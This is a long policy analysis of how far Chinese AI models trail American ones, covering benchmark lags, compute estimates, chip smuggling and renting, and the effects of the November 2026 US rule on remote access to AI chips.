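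Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, the building of what users see on a website. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was still well behind the best American models in cyber capabilities. Testers asked the models to turn 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained full control, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

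How far Kimi K3 lags behind American models depends heavily on the index. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, placed the model third in the world. Scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on that ranking, but 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index came from tasks for AI agents and short coding problems, in which Chinese developers were strong. The ECI gives more weight to difficult tests, and Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old American model on research-level mathematics.

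By late November, the Artificial Analysis ranking looked much worse for China. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a score of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. The change came partly from new American models and partly from a revised index, which added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one for how often a model invents facts. The scores alone therefore cannot show how much the gap grew after July.

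### How the lag has changed since 2024

The first Chinese model to overtake GPT-4 on the ECI did so in May 2024, 14 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The lag was much shorter for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. R1 scored 139.3, between OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 (136.6) and the full o1 of December (142.7), which put it one to four months behind. The gap was small enough that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

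The lag then grew again. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and no Chinese model had passed o3's ECI score by the end of the year. In the table, the lags for R1, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.6 follow from the published ECI scores, and the others are the testers' or analysts' own estimates.

| Date | Chinese model | Tests | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First to pass GPT-4 | ECI | 14 | Epoch AI |
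| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | ECI | 1–4 | Epoch AI |
| December 2025 | Qwen3-Max | ECI | 8 | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | ECI | 5 | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's combined scale | 6 | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 | UK AISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary | 4–5 | scaling01 |
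| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1–2 | scaling01 |
| Autumn 2026 | GLM 5.3 | Epoch AI's comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 | Tom's Hardware |

Chinese models' lag behind American ones shrank sharply between mid-2024 and early 2025. Since then it has mostly moved between four and eight months, without a steady trend. Some of this movement comes from release timing, because the lag grows by a month every month between Chinese releases and drops on the day a strong new model comes out. News coverage peaks on those days, which makes China seem to be catching up more often than it is.

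Tom's Hardware also reports that the lag could grow to nine months as American companies make distillation harder and the US government restricts rented compute. Too few Chinese models have come out since the November rule to test this forecast.

### What a score leaves out

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce a memorised solution instead of working it out. This is one reason to trust private tests such as PortBench more than public ones. Public tests can also become too easy. A mathematics test can no longer distinguish between the leading models when they all score above 95 per cent.

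Companies also have models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Scaling01 estimates the model's ECI score at 161 and projects that Chinese models will reach that level around March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a range of nine to 14 months. The projection assumes that the Chinese trend continues. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but scaling01 suspects that American companies hold back more, because they test for longer and worry about the legal risks of release.

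Reliability matters as much as the best result. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven of ten. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can try many times, but it will not be enough for a company that wants an agent to run its accounts.

The cost comparison favours Chinese models. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing firm Vals AI asked seven models to build the same fictional online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $48.99, Kimi K3 cost $11.91 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max cost $4.08, though OpenAI's budget model cost only $4.35. UK AISI found a proportionally larger gap on hacking tasks that both models always solved, where V4 Pro cost $0.28 a task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50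 at the developers' list prices.

A model can trail on every difficult test and still be the better buy. Polsia, an American start-up whose AI agents run companies' routine work, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of that work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax. Its founder told Businessweek that he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem. A government can use the lag to estimate when a dangerous ability is likely to appear in the other country, but the lag is a poor guide to which country's models businesses will choose.

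### Sixteen times the compute, half a year ahead

The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. It puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones, a smaller gap than one might expect from the difference in computing power.

China's lag is short relative to the gap in compute partly because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. A ratio of 16 to 1 is four doublings, and 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that compute alone should put China about 13 months behind, or a little over three months per doubling. The measured lag is only about half as long, and the compute gap doesn't explain why.

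Distillation is the most popular explanation for why the gap is not wider. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that it closes about half the gap, as much as having four times as many chips would. That is consistent with four times the chips being two doublings, or six and a half months. ChinaTalk similarly estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the American developers closely. The two estimates are not independent, because both publications draw on the same think tank's work.

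ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", a cycling term for saving energy by riding behind the leader. Besides distilling models, followers can copy methods that have already worked, buy similar training data, or benefit from leaks and espionage. Even a developer that copied nothing directly would save the compute the leader spent on failed ideas.

Another explanation is that Chinese developers use their compute better. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, by Epoch AI's estimate. Grok 3, which xAI released a month after R1, took nearly 90 times as many but scored slightly lower on the ECI. However, xAI may have used its chips badly, and such estimates cover only the training of the model itself, not earlier experiments or the compute behind any other model whose answers went into the training data.

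The 16-to-1 ratio may also exaggerate the difference in compute used to develop models. It covers whole countries, and American companies use many of their chips to serve customers. Chinese developers' rented and smuggled chips are also hard to count. If these developers have more compute than estimated, compute explains more of their progress.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that China's other supposed advantages explain much. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power is of little use without advanced chips. Chinese text makes up only about 1 per cent of the web, so developers in both countries train on much the same material. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

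Kimi K3's uneven results fit more than one explanation. The model was excellent at web design and poor at exploiting software flaws, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. A developer that trains its model mainly on American models' answers should do well where answers are plentiful and worse where American companies block them. Training aimed at popular benchmarks would produce the same pattern. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it launched the model, and none of them tested hacking.

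A better test would be for American companies to hold back every new model for six months. If Chinese developers depend on learning from American models, they would slow down too. If their progress is mostly their own, they would carry on at the same pace and overtake the American models on sale. Better defences against distillation should distinguish between these explanations in the same way, and reducing the number of chips Chinese developers can rent should show how much compute matters.

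Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and the American rule on remote access took effect the next month. If the lag grows in 2027, test scores alone will not show which change was responsible.

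## What trade and enforcement records show about chips reaching China

Nobody publishes a full count of the chips used for China's AI models. Chinese developers can buy foreign chips under an American licence, buy Chinese ones, smuggle in restricted chips or rent them in data centres abroad. How well the United States has contained compute depends mostly on how much these developers get by smuggling and renting. Smuggled chips are hard to count because smugglers try to leave no records.

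### Why chips are the easiest layer to contain

A government can control advanced AI chips near the source because so few companies make them. Nvidia and AMD design the restricted American chips, and TSMC makes the vast majority of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Because American rules apply to these chips abroad, the US government can require a licence for a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia even if it never passes through the United States.

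Chips are also physical goods, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them in one place, with enough electricity to run them. A thief could carry a model's weights on a hard drive. The newsletter ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips in its estimates of China's frontier compute. A supplier can visit a site that size and count the servers.

Customs officers have a harder job because a server full of AI chips looks much like other computer equipment. In June 2026, Malaysian officers opened a shipment at Kuala Lumpur airport declared as ordinary computer components and found 72 servers containing AI chips worth about $13 million, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026).

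### The American rules and the gaps they left

BIS's first broad rule, in October 2022, required a licence to export chips to China if they exceeded certain performance limits, including one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia reduced that speed and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS redrew the limits to cover them. It also restricted shipments of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau.

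Chinese companies still had two legal routes to AI chips. Nvidia's H20 stayed within the new limits, and Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth before the United States restricted it in April 2025. That was about 220,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The rule also did not make clear whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" the Chinese company that rented it, so Chinese firms could keep renting chips abroad.

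Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, used it to build AI models on Nvidia chips there, and planned to take the models home. Malaysia's government looked into the reports and found no evidence of illicit trade in chips, according to The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*. Both accounts can be true because the engineers did not need to move any chips.

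In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, which China needs for its own AI chips. This fast memory feeds data to an AI processor. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the rules as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry. Chinese companies could still design a chip and pay a foreign factory to make it. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed this by requiring factories to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted data-centre chip unless they could show otherwise. Some of the ways to show otherwise were weak. According to ChinaTalk, one was self-certification, which let manufacturers clear advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence.

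The AI Diffusion Rule, published the same week, was the first attempt to control how much compute built up in the rest of the world. It sorted countries into tiers: a small group of close allies could buy almost freely, countries under an arms embargo could buy almost nothing, and most others faced limits. Even so, a customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House put at roughly 1,700 advanced chips.

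Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In its annual report, BIS (2026) called the rule a "regulatory disaster" that would have suffocated the global AI industry. The administration took 18 months to replace it. In the meantime, BIS issued guidance asking exporters to look closely at foreign data centres that used more than 10 megawatts of power.

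Washington also lifted its restriction on H20 sales to China in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports itself. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China during the ban, between April and July.

Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200 went much further, because the H200 has the same TPP as the H100, which earlier rules had kept out of China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of this class. But when ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, BIS returned every application without a decision, according to ChinaTalk.

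### What investigators have found

The Justice Department made Operation Gatekeeper public on the same day that Trump announced the H200 decision (The Wire China, 2026). The case was against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The Justice Department alleges that after federal agents detained some of the equipment, one defendant discussed giving them false information about the final customer. In other cases, smugglers used shell companies or removed the chips from servers after an inspection.

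The largest case concerns Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors accuse several of its employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and Epoch AI reads other passages as implying that at least half of the $2.5 billion did.

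C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched public Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They paid about $1.7 million, or $30,000 a chip. The chips came through sellers with no credentials, as part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

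C4ADS also used Southeast Asian trade data to trace 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The two searches are good evidence that restricted chips reach China, including institutions with military links, but little evidence of how many do. Together they found about $15 million worth, less than 1 per cent of the value in the Super Micro case. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and considers its totals almost certainly too low.

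Import statistics record large amounts but do not show where the chips ended up. Taiwanese trade data show that Malaysia imported $2.74 billion of graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI, in April 2025. That was 3,400 per cent more than in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025). Smuggling would produce such a surge, but so would a boom in Malaysian data centres, whether they served Chinese customers or anyone else. To tell these apart, investigators would need to know how many chips later left Malaysia.

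Malaysia has begun to collect that information. Since July 2025, exporters of powerful American AI chips have had to notify the government at least 30 days in advance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). In November 2026 the trade minister said data centres would also have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

### The Megaspeed case

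The case that has drawn the most public attention is that of Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company. C4ADS cites press reports that it was Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion worth between 2022 and 2025. Those imports contained at least 136,000 chips, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 or so may be in China, but they could also be in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

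The US Justice and Commerce departments say they began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list a month later. The government added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026. That day's additions were the first since October 2025, according to the Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). For most of the time between the start of the investigation and the listing, the Commerce Department relied on Nvidia to stop selling voluntarily.

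BIS also blacklisted six other companies from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including a Singapore unit of Alibaba. A Commerce Department official said all six had some link to Megaspeed. In its filing, BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, which is a lower standard than proof that they had done so (quoted in Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). Megaspeed says it complies with export controls, and Alibaba denies ever diverting restricted chips. Singapore is conducting its own investigation.

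Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that the listing changes little for Megaspeed. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and BIS left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made products. Tom's Hardware replies that American export controls already covered advanced chips worldwide. Because of the listing, BIS will also presume that any licence application from Megaspeed should be denied. Without the Footnote 4 designation, though, the company may still be able to buy less powerful foreign-made chips.

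### Where China's compute comes from

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling starts with the known cases. Its database of diverted chips totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with 141,000 attributed to Super Micro and 111,000 to Megaspeed. Almost nine-tenths of the total therefore depends on two sets of allegations that no court had ruled on when Epoch AI made its estimate.

Epoch AI then adjusts for undiscovered smuggling. It assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of all smuggling, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Multiplying the known cases by four would give more than 1.1 million, but some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. After allowing for this, Epoch AI's median estimate is about 530,000.

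Epoch AI then checks this estimate against the Chinese black market, where reporters have found dozens of sellers. It multiplies the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each handles and adds chips that bypass them, which gives about 700,000. Giving more weight to the diversion cases, it combines the two results into a central estimate of 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two methods share few assumptions, so their rough agreement supports the estimate. But the ranges are so wide that they would overlap even if one method were wrong by a factor of two.

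| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | Period | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese production | About 1.2 million | To end of 2025 | Implied by Epoch AI's figures |
| H20 imports (included above) | 220,000 | 2024 to April 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Smuggled chips, known cases only | Nearly 300,000 | To end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Smuggled chips, including undetected | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | To end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
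| Smuggled chips, including undetected | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | To end of 2025 | ChinaTalk |
| Rented chips abroad | About 1.2 million | November 2026 | ChinaTalk |

Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's smuggling estimates differ mostly because they assume different types of chip. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 466,000 chips and ChinaTalk 378,000, a gap of less than a quarter, but the gap is nearly half when measured in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk assumed that the chips smuggled in 2025 were mainly H100s, while Epoch AI thinks about half were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The B200, a Blackwell chip, has a total processing performance (TPP) of 36,000, more than twice that of an H100. The Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times' reporting on the black market both support Epoch AI's assumption.

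The estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk projected its 2025 figure from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI adapted CNAS's method for its count of sellers. CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. The other sources it considered were legally imported H20s and Huawei's Ascend chips, some of which TSMC had made.

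If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, smuggled chips supplied about a third of the compute inside China at the end of 2025, but only about 3 per cent of the world's. That is about as much compute as one American company, xAI, had at the time. Smuggling on this scale matters a great deal to Chinese developers but still leaves them with far less compute than their American rivals.

By late 2026, renting was probably the larger source. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's total compute in November. The share rises to a third for compute that can train the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. In April, using an earlier model, ChinaTalk had put the share of total compute at more than a third. The size of that revision shows how uncertain these figures are, and ChinaTalk calls them illustrative.

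The evidence for renting comes from tracking data centres and working out who uses them. About 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. These sites and one in Batam, Indonesia, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026, by ChinaTalk's count. But outsiders usually have to infer who the tenants are. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, reports that 69 per cent of its revenue comes from a technology company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance.

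Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, found what he considers distinctive signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Chinese companies could only have rented or smuggled those chips. Unlike the capacity estimates, this evidence concerns chips that developers actually used, but it doesn't show whether they were rented or smuggled.

### The November 2026 rule, step by step

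BIS announced its remote access rule on Sunday 15 November and filed the text for public inspection the next day, so accounts differ on the release date. The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it.

A foreign data centre can provide companies from the barred countries with up to 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, before its suppliers need a licence. Fewer of the newer chips fit within that limit. The National Law Review calculates that it allows 334 B200s, or five of the large racks in which Nvidia sells them. The limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule allowed each customer every year.

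The limit applies to the data centre, not to each customer. If an operator in Johor rents 400 H100s to one Chinese company and 400 to another, the total is 12.7 million TPP, and the supplier needs a licence even though neither customer's share reaches the limit. Splitting the chips between two buildings doesn't avoid the limit if the sites share work over a network, because BIS counts linked data centres together.

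As in BIS's other chip rules, a company can fall under the rule because of where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance counts as Chinese. The rule also applies when a company from elsewhere rents the chips to train or supply models for a covered company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

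An exporter must obtain the data centre's records of its customers, including those customers' direct and indirect owners. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. These rules make it much harder for a supplier to claim it didn't know, though a smuggler can still provide false records. An operator that bought its chips for permitted customers must apply for a licence itself if it later wants to rent them to Chinese companies above the limit.

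The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the buyer intends to do with the chips. When reviewing applications, BIS considers how well a country's export controls work and how far the country cooperates on enforcement, according to the National Law Review (2026). To use the exemption for American-owned buyers, exporters must report monthly what they shipped and to whom. BIS also warned that it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or add companies in those countries to the Entity List, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

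Data centres that provide compute only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, need no licence under the remote access control, although the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption excludes systems that generate new content. It could matter greatly in Johor, because a short-video company can say that it uses its chips to recommend videos and then train a language model on the same chips overnight. McGuire calls the exemption a potential "loophole you can drive a Mack truck through" if BIS applies it broadly. To enforce its limits, BIS would need to know what the chips are used for as well as who is renting them.

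The text also leaves out data centres in the United States. Chips in Virginia have not been exported, so a Chinese company could rent them without triggering the rule. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this.

It is unclear whether BIS has the power to control rented compute at all. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it explicit authority, but Congress had not passed the bill when BIS issued the rule. According to WilmerHale, this support appears to show that BIS thought it needed a new law. BIS's legal argument relies on control over the hardware. If an operator starts using American chips for a forbidden purpose, BIS treats this as a transfer of the chips within the country, which its rules already cover.

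That argument is weaker for past contracts. BIS interprets its 2023 rule as having required a licence when a Chinese company used more than 50 per cent of a data centre's compute, and it advises companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements "contestable", and a company that relied on BIS's earlier advice about cloud services would have a reasonable defence.

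ChinaTalk estimates that every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops will put China's frontier compute a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. If the rule stopped half of it, the delay would be five or six months. The delay in models would probably be shorter than the delay in compute, because developers can also learn from American models. Pressure from US officials had an effect even before the rule came out. Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November.

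Data centres that already rent significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one face future export restrictions. BIS expects about 100 more licence applications a year and has given no criteria for deciding those about remote access. Its processing times have risen steeply in recent years, so delays could have the same effect on some data centres as refusals.

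## What the chip controls have done to Chinese developers

Chinese developers have far less compute than their American rivals, and they rent or smuggle much of what they have. The controls surely explain some of this shortage, but nobody can say how much, because there is no way to observe how much compute the same companies would have had without the U.S. restrictions.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

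The United States tightened its rules in stages and left legal gaps each time, so Chinese developers never faced a complete ban. China was trying to make its own chips regardless of the controls. Its government had set out to lead the world in AI five years before the first American chip rule, and in May 2024 it launched a third national chip fund of $47.5 billion, according to the newsletter AI Central. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that stronger American controls correlate with faster Chinese chip production. The correlation does not separate the effect of the controls from the effects of state money and worldwide demand for AI chips.

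American controls also raise demand for Chinese chips while limiting their supply. The ban on Nvidia's best chips gives Huawei customers it would otherwise have to win from a better rival, but the bans on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory limit how many chips Huawei can make for them. Chinese chipmakers can therefore have a record year while Chinese developers run short of chips. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the chip designer Moore Threads increased its third-quarter revenue almost nineteenfold in 2026. In the same month, Alibaba's chief executive warned that compute in China would be scarcest in 2027 and 2028.

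People who think the controls have slowed China point to the gap between American and Chinese chips. David Feith, in a piece for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that frontier AI increasingly rewards scale and that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He thinks the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027, largely because of the controls. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives more direct evidence. In it, engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that their research, and especially the release of new models, had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of compute. Most of that year came before the November 2026 rule on rented compute.

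The argument that the controls have sped up self-reliance rests largely on market share. Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier, and the bank UBS expects Chinese chipmakers to supply nearly 90 per cent of the market in 2028, according to the Hindustan Times (2026). But a company's share can also rise because a competitor sells less. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year before. That drop of more than 500,000 chips was nearly as large as Huawei's total shipments of 572,000.

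Others think the controls hold China back in the near term but make it more independent over time. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* accepts that they bought the United States time, but argues that they also led China to build a separate AI industry beyond Western influence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (2026) that he expects Chinese models to fall further behind in the near term and China's AI industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. This view seems the most plausible, but it leaves open how long the near term will last, which two groups of analysts have tried to estimate.

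### Months of compute delay

ChinaTalk estimates how many months the November rule will delay China's growth in compute. If Chinese companies reach a level of compute in June that they would have reached in March without the rule, the delay is three months. ChinaTalk counts only clusters big enough for frontier training, where rented chips make up about a third of the total.

If the rule permanently removed a third of China's frontier compute and the rest doubled every year, China would reach each level of compute seven months late. If the rest doubled only every two years, the delay would be 14 months. (These growth rates are illustrative, not ChinaTalk's.) The length of the delay therefore depends partly on how fast China can add compute from other sources, including its own factories.

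ChinaTalk estimates that stopping 10 percentage points of China's rented compute would add a little over a month to the US lead by the end of 2028. At that rate, stopping a fifth of it would add just over two months, and stopping four-fifths would add perhaps nine.

The share of rented compute that the rule stops is the largest unknown and accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results. It depends on how much rented compute the rule legally covers, how many licences BIS approves, and how much compute Chinese companies obtain anyway. If the rule covers 95 per cent of rented compute, BIS refuses licences for four-fifths of that, and a quarter of the refused compute reaches Chinese companies through intermediaries, the rule would stop 57 per cent and cause a delay of a little over six months.

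ChinaTalk thinks the rule covers nearly all the rented frontier compute that outsiders can see, so the main doubt is whether it will be enforced. One week after BIS issued the rule, Trump pressured Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang, who had resigned over the Megaspeed scandal. ChinaTalk took this as a reason to doubt that the Commerce Department would enforce the rule.

The estimate could be too low because it leaves out another part of the November rule, in which BIS ended self-certification by foreign chip factories. TSMC and Samsung have since begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. Some of the paused chips are for phones, and BIS will probably approve those, but any delay to data-centre chips would add to the loss of rented compute.

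The delay in models would probably be shorter than the delay in compute. If distillation kept closing about half the gap, as the Institute for Progress estimates, a six-month delay in compute would mean a delay of about three months in models. Better American defences against distillation would lengthen that delay.

### Two policies, and the factories that decide between them

*Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December, looks further ahead. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies under two American policies. In the transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the large American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales.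 Rhodium then considers what happens if China manages to expand its own chip production and what happens if it does not.

| American policy | Growth of Chinese chip output | US compute as a multiple of China's, 2027 | The same, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Weak | 7 | 5 |
| Transactional | Strong | 7 | 3 |
| Strict | Weak | 12 | 17 |
| Strict | Strong | 12 | 5 |

In 2027, the size of the American lead in compute depends most on the choice of policy. Strict enforcement would double the lead from 6 times China's compute to 12, because Chinese factories cannot replace the lost chips in a year. By 2030, the lead depends more on Chinese chip output, and under strict controls it could be anywhere from 5 to 17 times China's compute.

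The table also offers a test of the argument that controls backfire. Suppose China's chip industry succeeds because of strict controls, and would have stayed weak if Chinese companies could have kept renting American compute. The United States would then have 5 times China's compute in 2030 under either policy. Strict controls would have cost it the revenue from Chinese customers, but in the meantime it would have had a much larger lead than it would have had otherwise. The controls would leave the United States with a smaller lead in 2030 only if they sped up Chinese production by more than the difference between Rhodium's weak and strong cases.

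The implied gaps between models are less dramatic than these multiples. If each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months, as estimated, a lead of 12 times instead of 6 would put Chinese models about three months further behind, and a lead of 17 times instead of 5 almost six months. Rhodium's starting multiple of 6 is much lower than 80,000 Hours' 16, probably in part because Rhodium includes the compute that Chinese companies use abroad.

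How much a lead of a few months matters depends on what one expects from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human help. Rhodium describes one camp, including Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls, that thinks this may happen soon. This camp wants to use the American lead in compute before then, and argues that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down too. The other camp, which includes Huang, sees recursive self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI. In that case, a lead of several months matters much less, and a strong Chinese chip industry that lasts for decades matters more.

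Rhodium expects Beijing to continue building its own chips and Trump not to commit fully to either policy, because of fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House. Either policy would first require the United States to stop chip smuggling and unregulated renting, since Chinese companies have little reason to accept American terms for compute they can get without them.

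### Delayed models and nervous companies

The first reports of delays came within days of the November rule. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November and missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, attributes the delay partly to increasingly effective American safeguards against distillation. The report's anonymous source said the new limits on compute could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

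The rule is very unlikely to have caused Z.ai to miss its November date, because it took effect late that month and gave existing data centres 90 days to obtain licences. For now, GLM-5.5 is better evidence that Chinese developers depend on American models than that they depend on American chips. In late November, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and says its new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

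Chan argues that losing rented chips should slow a developer's next flagship model, while blocking distillation should slow the updates between major releases. Pretraining, which gives a model its basic abilities, takes an enormous amount of compute. Distillation trains a model on a better model's answers, which are especially useful in post-training, when developers refine the model.

Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents its training compute, mostly abroad. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, each six months apart. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the company expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. In that case, Kimi K4 might arrive around the middle of 2027. This is a worst-case forecast for one of the most exposed companies, so it is weak evidence about China as a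 whole.

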